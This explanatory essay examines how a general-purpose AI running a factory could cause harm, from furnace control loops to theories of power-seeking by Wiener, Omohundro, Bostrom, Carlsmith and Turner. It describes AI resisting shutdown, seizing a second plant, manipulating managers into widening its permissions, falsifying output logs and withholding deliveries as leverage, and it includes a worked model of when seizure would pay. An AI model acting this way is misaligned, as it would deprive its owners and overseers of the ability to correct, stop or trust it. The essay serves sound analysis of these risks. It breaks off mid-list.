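# How a general-purpose AI could cause harm through the control it is given over factories and other systems

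## What it means to put an AI in control of a factory

A general-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, unlike a system built for a single function such as regulating temperature. If it can plan and give instructions, it can also run machinery, order materials or manage suppliers, if someone gives it the necessary access. Some writers on AI safety argue that such a system could be dangerous without weapons, because authority over ordinary equipment and business would be enough.

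The claim has two parts. The first is that an AI can do damage with the control people give it, as any human plant manager can. Whoever sets the temperature of a furnace, for example, can ruin the steel in it. Hardly anyone would dispute this part, and the disagreement is about how large the damage could get. The second part is that control can bring more control, because a plant earns money, money buys equipment and services, and customers come to depend on their supplier. This requires either that the AI have some reason to extend its reach or that people keep handing over authority for reasons of their own.

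*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that control of resources might help a system reach some other objective. Control would then be an instrumental goal (something sought because it helps to achieve another aim, as money can), but this does not mean that every capable AI must seek power. The paper also insists that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. That rule is useful here because a case of software wrecking a machine is not evidence that an AI would use one plant to gain control of a second.

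People who take the claim seriously disagree about what would cause the harm. Some worry about a misaligned AI, one that pursues objectives its developers or users did not intend, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a factory AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. Others think that mistakes would be enough, or a slow handover of decisions that nobody reverses. A third group expects engineering and institutions to contain the danger. To assess any of these views, it helps to know what there is to control in a factory.

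### How a plant runs

A metal parts firm, for example, cuts steel brackets and shafts to shape, hardens them in a furnace and sells them to other manufacturers. Like any modern plant, its factory depends on computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, together called operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how such a plant works, with the control loop as its basic unit.

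In the furnace, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the temperature someone has chosen, and calculates a correction. The simplest controllers, such as an ordinary thermostat, only switch the heat fully on or off. A proportional controller makes the correction proportional to the gap between the reading and the set point, and sends it to an actuator, in this case a fuel valve, which opens or closes a little. The temperature changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and people may be unable to keep up reliably with the faster loops, which is one reason for automating them. The process takes no intelligence, and the controller has no information about what the steel is for or whether the set point is sensible.

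Supervisory software coordinates the control loops. NIST describes production cells in plants that make separate parts rather than a continuous product like petrol. Each cell has a machine controller that works on the part and a robot controller that handles raw stock and finished pieces. A supervisory system in each cell coordinates the two controllers, and a main supervisory system coordinates the cells, sending them set points and collecting their data. Human operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change set points and adjust the controllers. Many plants also connect the control system to the company's business network so that managers can see what the plant is producing.

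Safety interlocks are devices, separate from normal control, that stop or block a process when a dangerous condition arises. On a furnace, an interlock might cut off the fuel above a fixed temperature, regardless of the controller's commands. More elaborate versions, which according to NIST are used mostly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities, combine sensors, decision logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state once it crosses a predetermined threshold. Designers traditionally kept interlocks physically and logically apart from the control system, so that a fault in one would leave the other working. Some newer designs let the two communicate, or put both functions in a single device. Whether an AI that controls the line could also affect the interlocks therefore depends on how engineers built the particular plant, as does much of the protection the interlocks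 give.

### Four levels of authority

An AI could hold very different amounts of authority in the metal-parts plant. Four levels cover most of the range:

1. Advising. The AI reads plant data and makes recommendations, and a person decides what to do.
2. Adjusting settings within limits. The AI changes set points itself, inside a band that engineers have fixed.
3. Running the line. The AI decides what each cell makes and when, starts and stops machines, and responds to faults.
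4. Buying, selling and contracting for the firm. The AI spends the firm's money and makes agreements in its name.

An AI that only gives advice can cause harm only through the people who rely on it. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies issued guidance on such uses, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It includes an invented example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, in which the operator records the risk that staff will replace equipment too early. Staff at the metal-parts plant could similarly replace a burner unnecessarily, or leave a worn one in place because the AI raised no alarm.

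An AI that only advises has a mostly mild form of control, but the person receiving the advice is a weaker check than it may seem. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, and can miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it. Language models can also invent plausible readings or explanations. If the shift supervisor accepts every recommendation, the AI is in effect setting the furnace temperature.

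With authority to adjust settings, the AI can make changes without anyone's approval. It might lower the hardening temperature to save fuel, stay within its permitted range, and produce a week of shafts that look fine but crack under load. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The limits still cap the damage if the engineers chose them well. This is harder than it looks, because temperature and conveyor speed ranges that are safe separately may not be safe together at their extremes.

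An AI that runs the line chooses actions as well as settings. It can keep a machine going past its service date, send the wrong stock to a cell or halt production, and a bad decision can injure someone if no interlock stops it. It would probably also supply much of the information on the operators' screens, so the people meant to correct it would be relying partly on its own reports. A NIST guide lists incidents that operational technology may face, including altered instructions or alarm thresholds that damage equipment or endanger life, and false information that leads operators to do the wrong thing. The guide is mainly about intruders, though it includes human error among the causes. An AI running the line could cause the same incidents without an intrusion.

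An AI with commercial authority can affect things outside the factory. In *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (The Conversation, 2023), Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, describes how an AI could move from adviser to executive. An AI can already guide someone through building a conservatory; in future it might manage the project, choosing the contractors and paying them directly from the owner's budget. With company accounts, it might go from suggesting remedies to recovering debts and transferring money, and in medicine, from reading an X-ray to prescribing the treatment. The AI's analysis could be the same in both roles, but as an executive it would act on its conclusions without a person first deciding whether to.

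Thierry concludes that an AI would not have to be in charge of nuclear weapons to be a serious threat, and that the danger depends largely on whether people decide to give it executive control. His article is an opinion piece, and the disasters it describes in air traffic, banking, heating and food production are imagined rather than drawn from incidents or tests. Most of them assume the AI has authority over a whole sector, which is far more than control of one firm's accounts. He worries mainly that AI, because it has no emotions, could pick a rational but monstrous solution. The argument about control doesn't need that premise, since an AI that orders ten times too much steel will bankrupt a small firm whether or not it has emotions.

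Giving the AI commercial authority at the metal-parts firm adds bad contracts, unpaid suppliers and cheap steel to the possible harms. It also gives the second half of the claim its first real support. An AI that can spend money could rent computing power, pay outside contractors for work that nobody at the plant has seen, or buy a stake in a supplier. An AI that can only adjust a furnace may ruin a lot of steel, but it could not do any of these things.

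Firms need not go through these levels in order. In CISA's table of AI uses, the models used near the machinery are mostly predictive ones built for narrower jobs, while language models and AI agents (software that takes actions on its own as well as producing text) are typically used in the business networks. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. So a firm may well let a general-purpose AI control spending before it lets one control machinery.

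### Granted control and seized control

The four levels suit a single plant. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) provides terms that work for any system. The report comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It looks at three things outside the AI rather than at the AI's capabilities, because researchers have not agreed which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, or at what threshold.

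The deployment context is what an AI system is used for and the environment it is used in. Stix and colleagues compare a military AI that transcribes old documents with one that works in a targeting system. The environment is the same, but the stakes are very different. An affordance is a resource or channel through which the system can affect the world, such as an email account, a network connection or a robot arm. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance, including any limits on that use. An AI may be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read it, or it may have permission to post but be unable to do so until it is connected to the site.

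On the furnace, the affordance is a connection that lets the AI change the set point, and the permission is the band of temperatures it may choose. Engineers can build that band into the controller, so that it rejects anything outside. Or they can write it into the AI's instructions and leave the connection open to any value, and then the only thing keeping the furnace within limits is that the AI follows instructions. On paper the two arrangements grant identical authority. (Stix and colleagues recommend keeping affordances and permissions to the minimum that the task needs.)

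An AI has granted control of a system when people have deliberately given it authority over that system, and seized control when it has taken that authority without permission. Stix and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in describing two ways a society could become vulnerable. In the first, people make the choices that lead there, by misjudging the AI, accepting more risk in return for more usefulness, or following competitors who have already done so. In the second, the AI gets around its limits, for instance by exploiting a security weakness to reach resources that nobody meant it to have.

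In the metal-parts plant, all four levels on the list count as granted control, up to the power to sign contracts. An AI would be seizing control if, for example, it had purchasing authority and used the link between the business network and the plant to get into the furnace controls.

Some cases are hard to classify as either granted or seized control. Suppose that the AI uses a misleading report to persuade the plant manager to widen its temperature band. By the definitions, this is granted control because the manager authorised the change, even though the AI prompted it. Stix and colleagues expect this to matter with more advanced systems, and advise planning for AI that manipulates poorly informed users into giving it more control. Or suppose that the AI uses its ordinary purchasing authority to buy a competitor's plant and connects itself to the machines there. It seems to have used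 granted control to seize more, since nobody authorised it to control the second plant. The second half of the claim depends heavily on whether cases like this are realistic.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating control to an AI does not by itself establish a permanent loss of human control, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. For example, a firm whose AI handles buying, sales and the production line has delegated nearly everything, but its owners have not lost control of the AI if they can still switch it off and run the plant by hand.

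### Degrees of harm

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop an AI system, but definitions differ on whether it includes cases where control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and doesn't specify whether they can recover that ability. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues observe that a literal reading of the European wording would already cover cases such as one in which a coding AI deleted a company's production database against explicit instructions. The report's definition would not, because recovery was simple. They propose three degrees of loss of control instead.

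| Degree | What it covers | Boundary | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in losses | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

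The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Harm below the boundary is a deviation, which they do not count as loss of control proper. A ruined batch or a wrecked furnace at the metal-parts plant is a deviation, and so, presumably, is an accident that kills an operator, because the scale measures harm in money. One ordinary-sized plant could hardly reach the bounded category by itself. That would take something like faulty parts in a very large number of vehicles, or the same AI making the same error in many plants at once.

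Another weakness is that the researchers used a single cost estimate for the two things the scale is meant to measure, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their chart therefore cannot show an event that is terrible but short, or one that is minor but impossible to stop. They list such cases as future work.

To find out what other authors mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate what the outcome would cost, and the researchers roughly calculated half of those estimates themselves. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity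 incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Both infrastructure scenarios come from one publication by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. One concerns large power cuts. In the other, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline and begin a slow recovery. Manufacturing is not one of the categories.

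The count covers what authors have described, and Stix and colleagues say they do not estimate how likely any of it is. They picked works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, where one would expect to find dramatic outcomes. They also required each scenario to be concrete enough to quantify, which tilts the count further toward extinction because, as they note, extinction is unusually easy to quantify. An industrial accident of uncertain size is much harder to quantify, so it is more likely to be left out.

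## The view that an AI with aims of its own would need no weapons

A wrecked furnace and human extinction lie at opposite ends of the scale that Stix and colleagues drew up. The people who worry most about misaligned AI think that one line of reasoning connects the two, and no step of it requires a weapon. It has four premises:

1. The AI plans towards an objective, choosing actions by how well they serve it.
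2. The objective differs from what the people in charge want.
3. More control over equipment, money or materials would serve the objective.
4. The authority the AI already holds is enough to start acting on such a plan.

If all four premises are true of the AI running the metal-parts plant, it has a reason to do damage and to extend its control, and the firm has already given it the means to do both. The argument took about sixty years to reach this form, and most contributors defended only some of the premises.

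### Wiener's bottle factory and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that they can therefore always correct it. His counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers. It compared the games it had won with those it had lost and adjusted the weight it gave to features such as the number of pieces on each side. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

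Wiener thought people might eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps only after it had finished acting. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because no sensation tells him where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch can be just as helpless if he doesn't know in time that he should use it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot efficiently interrupt had better give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

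The bottle factory supports the premise that a machine's objectives can differ from what people want, and it shows that the control people grant a machine is enough to cause at least some damage. It is a slightly odd illustration of speed, because an owner who looked into his warehouse would notice six months of bottles. But Wiener's factory only makes bottles. It doesn't acquire a second factory or resist the owner when he arrives. Wiener came closest to describing such behavior in an analogy with slavery. He wrote that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the two do not go together, so clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners.

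Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

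Samuel's reply does not refute Wiener's example of the bottle factory. The owner asked for maximum productivity and got it, so nothing came out of the machine that he had not put in, but he still went bankrupt. Wiener and Samuel largely agreed on who would be at fault. In 1952 Wiener had attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel (1981), in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, thought that conclusion still valid. He objected that people who followed Wiener's point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

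The main disagreement is over what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, known in AI safety as instrumental goals. If a program has to harden shafts and works out that it must first order fuel, ordering fuel is such a goal. Samuel assumed that these goals would be as harmless as the human purpose behind them, but later writers deny this.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) revived Samuel's objection. It argues that people define a chess program's search space (the positions and moves it can consider) and how it searches, so the goal is theirs and the program has none. This seems right about chess programs, but they are harmless because their search space is small, regardless of whose goal they pursue. A chess program never considers bribing its opponent because bribery isn't among its moves. A general-purpose AI with a firm's email account and bank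 details can consider anything people do by email and bank transfer, and nobody has listed those options in advance. Developers also train such systems on data instead of writing out their rules, so Samuel's description fits them less well than it fitted his own program.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that more control serves almost any objective, a premise missing from Wiener's factory example. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are "present unless explicitly counteracted". The word does not imply feelings. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a robot that only plays chess. He argued that without special precautions it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and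 acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro gave the reasoning in a ten-minute talk in March 2008, which he later published as a transcript (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*). He counts as intelligent any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, however its makers built it. A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play while it is off, so letting people turn it off would serve that goal very badly. It would also play less chess if its goal were changed, so it protects the goal it has. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot tries to get more of them, and its goal gives it no reason to consider the people who have them now.

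Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's argument, gives more modest examples. Its chess robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It would also have reason to put copies of itself in different places, so that losing one would matter less. For an AI whose goal is hardening shafts, a second plant would add capacity and serve as a backup if the first were lost.

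Omohundro expected advanced systems to become this single-minded because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that cannot be drained of resources in this way must behave as if it assigned every outcome a numerical utility and maximised the average utility it expected. Competitors push people and firms towards consistency by exploiting their mistakes. Omohundro thought that an AI able to improve itself would look for its own mistakes before anyone exploited them.

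The theorem concerns the consistency of preferences and barely restricts their content. An AI that cared above all about staying within its permissions could be perfectly consistent and would not break into anything. Consistency leads an AI to acquire resources only if its goal concerns something in the world that more resources would increase or make more certain. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for exceptions, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions one, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

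He was pessimistic about counteracting the drives in practice. He said an AI would treat a barrier as a problem to solve, and if developers gave it an aversion to editing its own code, it might build another agent to do the editing. That example works because the AI is averse only to doing the editing itself, not to having its code changed. Whether developers could instil a broader aversion depends on training methods, so it can't be settled by the argument from consistency.

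A badly chosen goal can also go wrong without leading the AI to expand. Omohundro pointed out that a robot with the goal of raising an internal count of games won could raise the count directly and stop playing. Similarly, a plant AI whose goal is to raise the output figure in the production log could enter false figures, which is much easier than acquiring a second plant.

### Bostrom's paperclip factory

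Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. A well-meaning team of programmers might give it that goal by mistake. It would then turn first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

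In this version, factories appear only at the end, and nobody has put the AI in charge of one. Bostrom's later version, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts with the AI managing production in a factory.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates two claims that the example combines. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It supports the premise about differing objectives, because it means that an AI won't correct a bad objective simply by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This is a more careful form of Omohundro's point.

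The book calls what happens to the Earth infrastructure profusion, meaning that the AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, Bostrom thought that even modest goals could lead to this. An AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made ten, so checking again or building better equipment to check with is always worth slightly more to it than stopping.

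According to the summary, a machine clever enough to know what its owner meant would still have the goal its programmers wrote down. This argument applies to an AI with a written goal. Developers of today's language models mostly shape objectives through training, so the corresponding worry is that training may instil objectives they did not intend.

In Bostrom's story, the AI extends its control from one factory to the whole Earth almost entirely because it is superintelligent. It can out-plan everyone and invent whatever technology it needs, so the authority it starts with hardly matters. Authority would matter much more for a less capable system, because people would have to give it whatever control it could not take by outsmarting them.

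### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the argument more precise in his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as engineering, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. They need not be superintelligent. Carlsmith divided the risk into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

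| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Firms and governments have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
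| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The individual estimates are one person's judgements rather than measurements, but they show that he had most doubt about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether power-seeking would grow into a general takeover.

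Carlsmith supports all four premises and assigns them probabilities. His claim about incentives explains how an AI would come to hold authority, since people would grant it authority because it was useful. His damage threshold is about 700 times the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues begin to count loss of control, because he was thinking of many systems in many places.

### Three routes to harm in the metal-parts plant

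Suppose a misaligned AI runs the plant's production line, has some commercial authority, and aims to make as many parts as possible. It could do harm through the plant in at least three ways.

An AI running a factory could increase output by postponing maintenance and pushing the furnace and conveyor beyond their safe limits. This would wear out the machines and may injure someone, even though the AI doesn't intend to damage the plant. An AI that planned far enough ahead would look after its machines, but one that aimed only to maximize this month's output would have no reason to. How far it could push the equipment depends on whether the furnace controller enforces the permitted operating range, and on what the interlocks prevent.

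An AI could also divert output and resources to another end. If brackets are quicker to make than shafts and the objective counts both equally, the AI will turn steel bought for shafts into brackets that nobody ordered. This resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the system also controls purchasing. An AI with access to company accounts could also spend the firm's money on computing power or on machines at another site, using one kind of control to gain another. Because nothing breaks, the evidence is in the accounts and the stockroom. If the AI also writes the stock reports, the owners need an independent way to count the stock.

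The last route is for the AI to withhold what others depend on. A car maker with two days' stock of shafts has to stop production about two days after deliveries stop. An AI running the shaft plant could openly make deliveries conditional on being left in charge. It might not need to threaten anyone, because managers who know that switching it off will halt deliveries for weeks already have a reason to leave it on. Control of one ordinary plant gives little leverage, because the customer can find another supplier and the owners can run the line by hand if their staff still know how. Withholding becomes serious where there is no substitute, as with the hospitals and ports in Kalra and Boudreaux's scenario.

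### When taking a second line would pay

Omohundro's claim that resources help with almost any goal leaves out the risk of trying to get them. An AI that tries to gain more control may lose the control it already has, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss.

Suppose the production line makes 100 units a day, and the AI's objective is to maximise the number it expects to make over 30 days. If it stays within its permissions, it makes 3,000. It could instead stop production for 5 days while it tries to gain control of a second, identical line without permission. If it succeeds, the two lines make 5,000 units in the remaining 25 days. If people stop it, it makes nothing. If the probability of success is p, the attempt yields 5,000 × p units on average, which is more than 3,000 when p is above 60%.

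Over 300 days the AI makes 30,000 units by staying within its permissions and 59,000 by succeeding, so the threshold falls to about 51%. For a period of T days, the threshold is T / (2 × (T − 5)). It approaches 50% as the period grows, because the five lost days become a smaller share of the total and the second line doubles output on all the others. Shorter periods raise the threshold. At 10 days the AI would need to be certain of success to break even, and below 10 days even certain success would produce fewer units than staying within its permissions.

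People can also change the result by penalizing failure, so that being caught is worse for the AI than making nothing. Suppose that being caught counts as minus 3,000 units. Without the penalty, an AI with a 70% chance of success would expect 3,500 units from a seizure over 30 days, and would attempt it. The penalty lowers the expected value to 2,600 units, so the AI doesn't try. Over 300 days, the same penalty is too small to deter the AI, and a penalty of roughly 38,000 units would be needed.

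Risk aversion also gives the AI a reason not to make the attempt. Economists often model risk aversion by letting each additional unit count for less than the one before, for example by using the square root of the total. A limit built into the objective has a stronger effect. If the objective counts only parts from the line the AI has permission to run, even a successful attempt leaves it with 25 days of output instead of 30, so it can never gain by trying.

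| What the AI's objective counts | Chance of success needed over 30 days | Over 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| All units made | 60% | 51% |
| All units, minus 3,000 if people stop the AI | 75% | 53% |
| The square root of all units made | 77% | 71% |
| Only units from the permitted line | Never pays | Never pays |

*Superintelligence 12* likewise suggests avoiding infrastructure profusion through risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. One commenter there adds that people rarely maximise anything and instead settle for a good enough answer, as the economist Herbert Simon observed. The commenter expects intelligent machines to do the same. An AI content with 3,000 units would not need a second production line.

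Bostrom's ten-paperclip example shows how such limits can fail. Suppose an AI's only goal is to fill an order for 3,000 units, and there is a 10% chance that a breakdown on its one production line will prevent this. If a second line would make the order certain, but a failed attempt to get one would lose the order, the AI would try only if its chance of success were above 90%. If it could get the spare capacity without risk, it would always do so. The goal therefore needs to limit how certain the AI tries to be of filling the order, as well as how many units it makes.

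The model is crude. A program might keep the first line running during the attempt, which would lower the threshold to 50% over either period. The model also omits the option of leasing a second line honestly, which critics of the argument expect to be cheaper than seizing one. And it takes the chance of success as given, though that depends heavily on how much authority the firm has given the program.

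### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

The calculation assumes one particular objective. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied many possible objectives in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), the first substantial mathematical treatment of instrumental convergence. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

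Suppose the plant AI can either accept shutdown, which is permanent, or stay on and then settle permanently into making brackets, making shafts or standing idle. If it cares only about the long run, its objective amounts to four values, one for each outcome. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. Staying on is optimal three times out of four because three of the four outcomes require it, not because the setup is biased towards survival or factories.

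The theorem generalises this counting. Suppose the long-run options available after one action include a copy of those available after another action, and more besides. Then for any objective, at least as many rearrangements of its values favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues also defined power formally. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

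where V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The average runs over a range of possible objectives. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different things, and under suitable symmetries in the environment, optimal policies tend to move towards states that have more of it.

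This supports the premise that control serves most possible objectives, but it doesn't give the probability that a real AI has one of them. Developers don't pick objectives at random, and they train an AI to accept shutdown so that it ends up among the 6 cases instead of the 18. The count also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If the AI's objective distinguished five different things that might happen at the plant after its shutdown, five of the eight outcomes would involve shutdown, and the majority would favor shutdown.

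Applying results about optimal policies to trained systems is harder still. Turner and colleagues cautioned that policies learned in practice are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Developers use reward to adjust a system's behaviour during training, but the resulting system need not pursue reward, as Turner has since argued at length. In a 2022 paper, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result from optimal policies to a wider class of decision-making procedures, but it still depends on counting possible settings of the system. Tests of actual AI agents provide more direct evidence of what training produces.

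### "It has no body" and "it would have to hate us"

Software can act on the physical world without hands, contrary to a common objection, if the equipment takes electronic commands, as the fuel valve, conveyor and stock-handling robot in the metal-parts plant already do. When a job needs hands, an AI with purchasing authority can pay a contractor to do it. Bostrom went further in 2003 and suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. He cited some preliminary experimental evidence, but this came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-playing exercise, in which a person played the AI. The exercise shows that one person can sometimes persuade another, which is weak evidence about machines.

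The objection was a good one for a long time. Samuel wrote in 1981 that Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified". He thought the automatic factory had been slow to arrive because people in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it was to connect computers to the physical world, and in particular how much even menial factory work depends on sight. He also thought the automatic factory was on its way. As engineers connect more machinery, the objection applies in fewer cases, though it still has some force in a plant where people load the steel and replace the burners. If those workers walk out, the AI's control of the line is worth very little after the first breakdown. How long that remains true depends on how quickly automated industry grows.

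The objection about hatred is mistaken because the argument does not require an AI to hate anyone. The AI that turns steel meant for shafts into brackets is not hostile to the car maker. The harm comes from what the AI's goal leaves out, as with Omohundro's chess robot, which he says behaves like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more interesting version of this objection, which *Superintelligence 12* quotes. He argued that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart is not the same as wanting something, he said, and humans want to dominate because of natural selection, which AI has not gone through. Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. His own orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are separate, and he too warned against expecting humanlike motives in machines. But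 Pinker concluded that an AI would have no reason to take over, whereas Bostrom thought that almost any open-ended goal would give it one.

Pinker's objection would be stronger if he aimed it at the AI's objective instead of its motive. Someone has to produce an AI that pursues one open-ended goal over a long period and disregards what it is permitted to do, and firms have little reason to want such a system running their plants. Omohundro and Bostrom would answer that nobody needs to want it, because a harmless-looking goal, such as making as many parts as possible, already fits that description.

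## The view that mistakes or a gradual handover are enough

Other writers think that AI could do a great deal of harm even if Pinker is right and no AI ever seeks power. Some worry about accidents, in which an AI's design, instructions or information are wrong and it does damage with the authority people gave it. Others worry about a gradual handover, in which firms and governments delegate one decision after another to AI until people can no longer direct the economy.

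*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes harms caused by an AI failing at something people want from harms caused by it succeeding at something they don't want. Most accidents are of the first kind, but a gradual handover depends on AIs doing their jobs well, since firms wouldn't keep delegating to software that wrecked their machines.

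### Objectives that leave something out

In their 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. In one of their examples, a robot has to move a box across a room and, as a side effect, knocks over a vase in its path. The robot's objective is to move the box and includes no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot would break any number of them to save even a little time. The designers could add such a penalty, but the room contains many other things the robot could damage.

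An objective can also reward the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this specification gaming, meaning that a system technically satisfies its instructions but violates what people intended by them.

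A similar omission could be expensive in the metal-parts plant. Suppose that the line can run at any speed s from 0 to 10. Each unit of speed earns $1,000 a day, and wear on the machines costs $100 a day times the square of the speed, so the daily profit is

1,000s − 100s²

Profit is highest at a speed of 5, where the firm makes $2,500 a day. An AI whose objective counts only output will choose 10, and wear will then cost the firm all of the $10,000 it earns. To cause this loss, the AI only has to be good at raising output. It doesn't need a long-term plan or any goal involving a second plant.

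The firm can fix the problem by penalizing the AI for wear on the machines, but only if someone thinks to include it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed a more general remedy, a penalty for any change to the AI's surroundings, so that designers would not have to list everything the AI should not damage. This is hard to apply in a factory, because the AI has to change things to do its job. If the penalty is too strong, the AI leaves the steel in the yard, and if it is too weak, the machines still wear out.

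An AI with a badly specified objective counts as misaligned, but it may have no use for more control, just as the boat agent had no reason to leave the lagoon.

### A controller with a false picture of the process

An AI with a good objective can still cause an accident if it is wrong about what is happening. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this idea central to her account of accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argued that every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process it controls. A thermostat's model is little more than the current temperature, while an experienced operator's includes how the furnace behaves on a cold morning. When the model doesn't match the process, the controller can issue commands that would be correct if the model were accurate but are dangerous in the real situation.

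Leveson listed four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

1. The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires.
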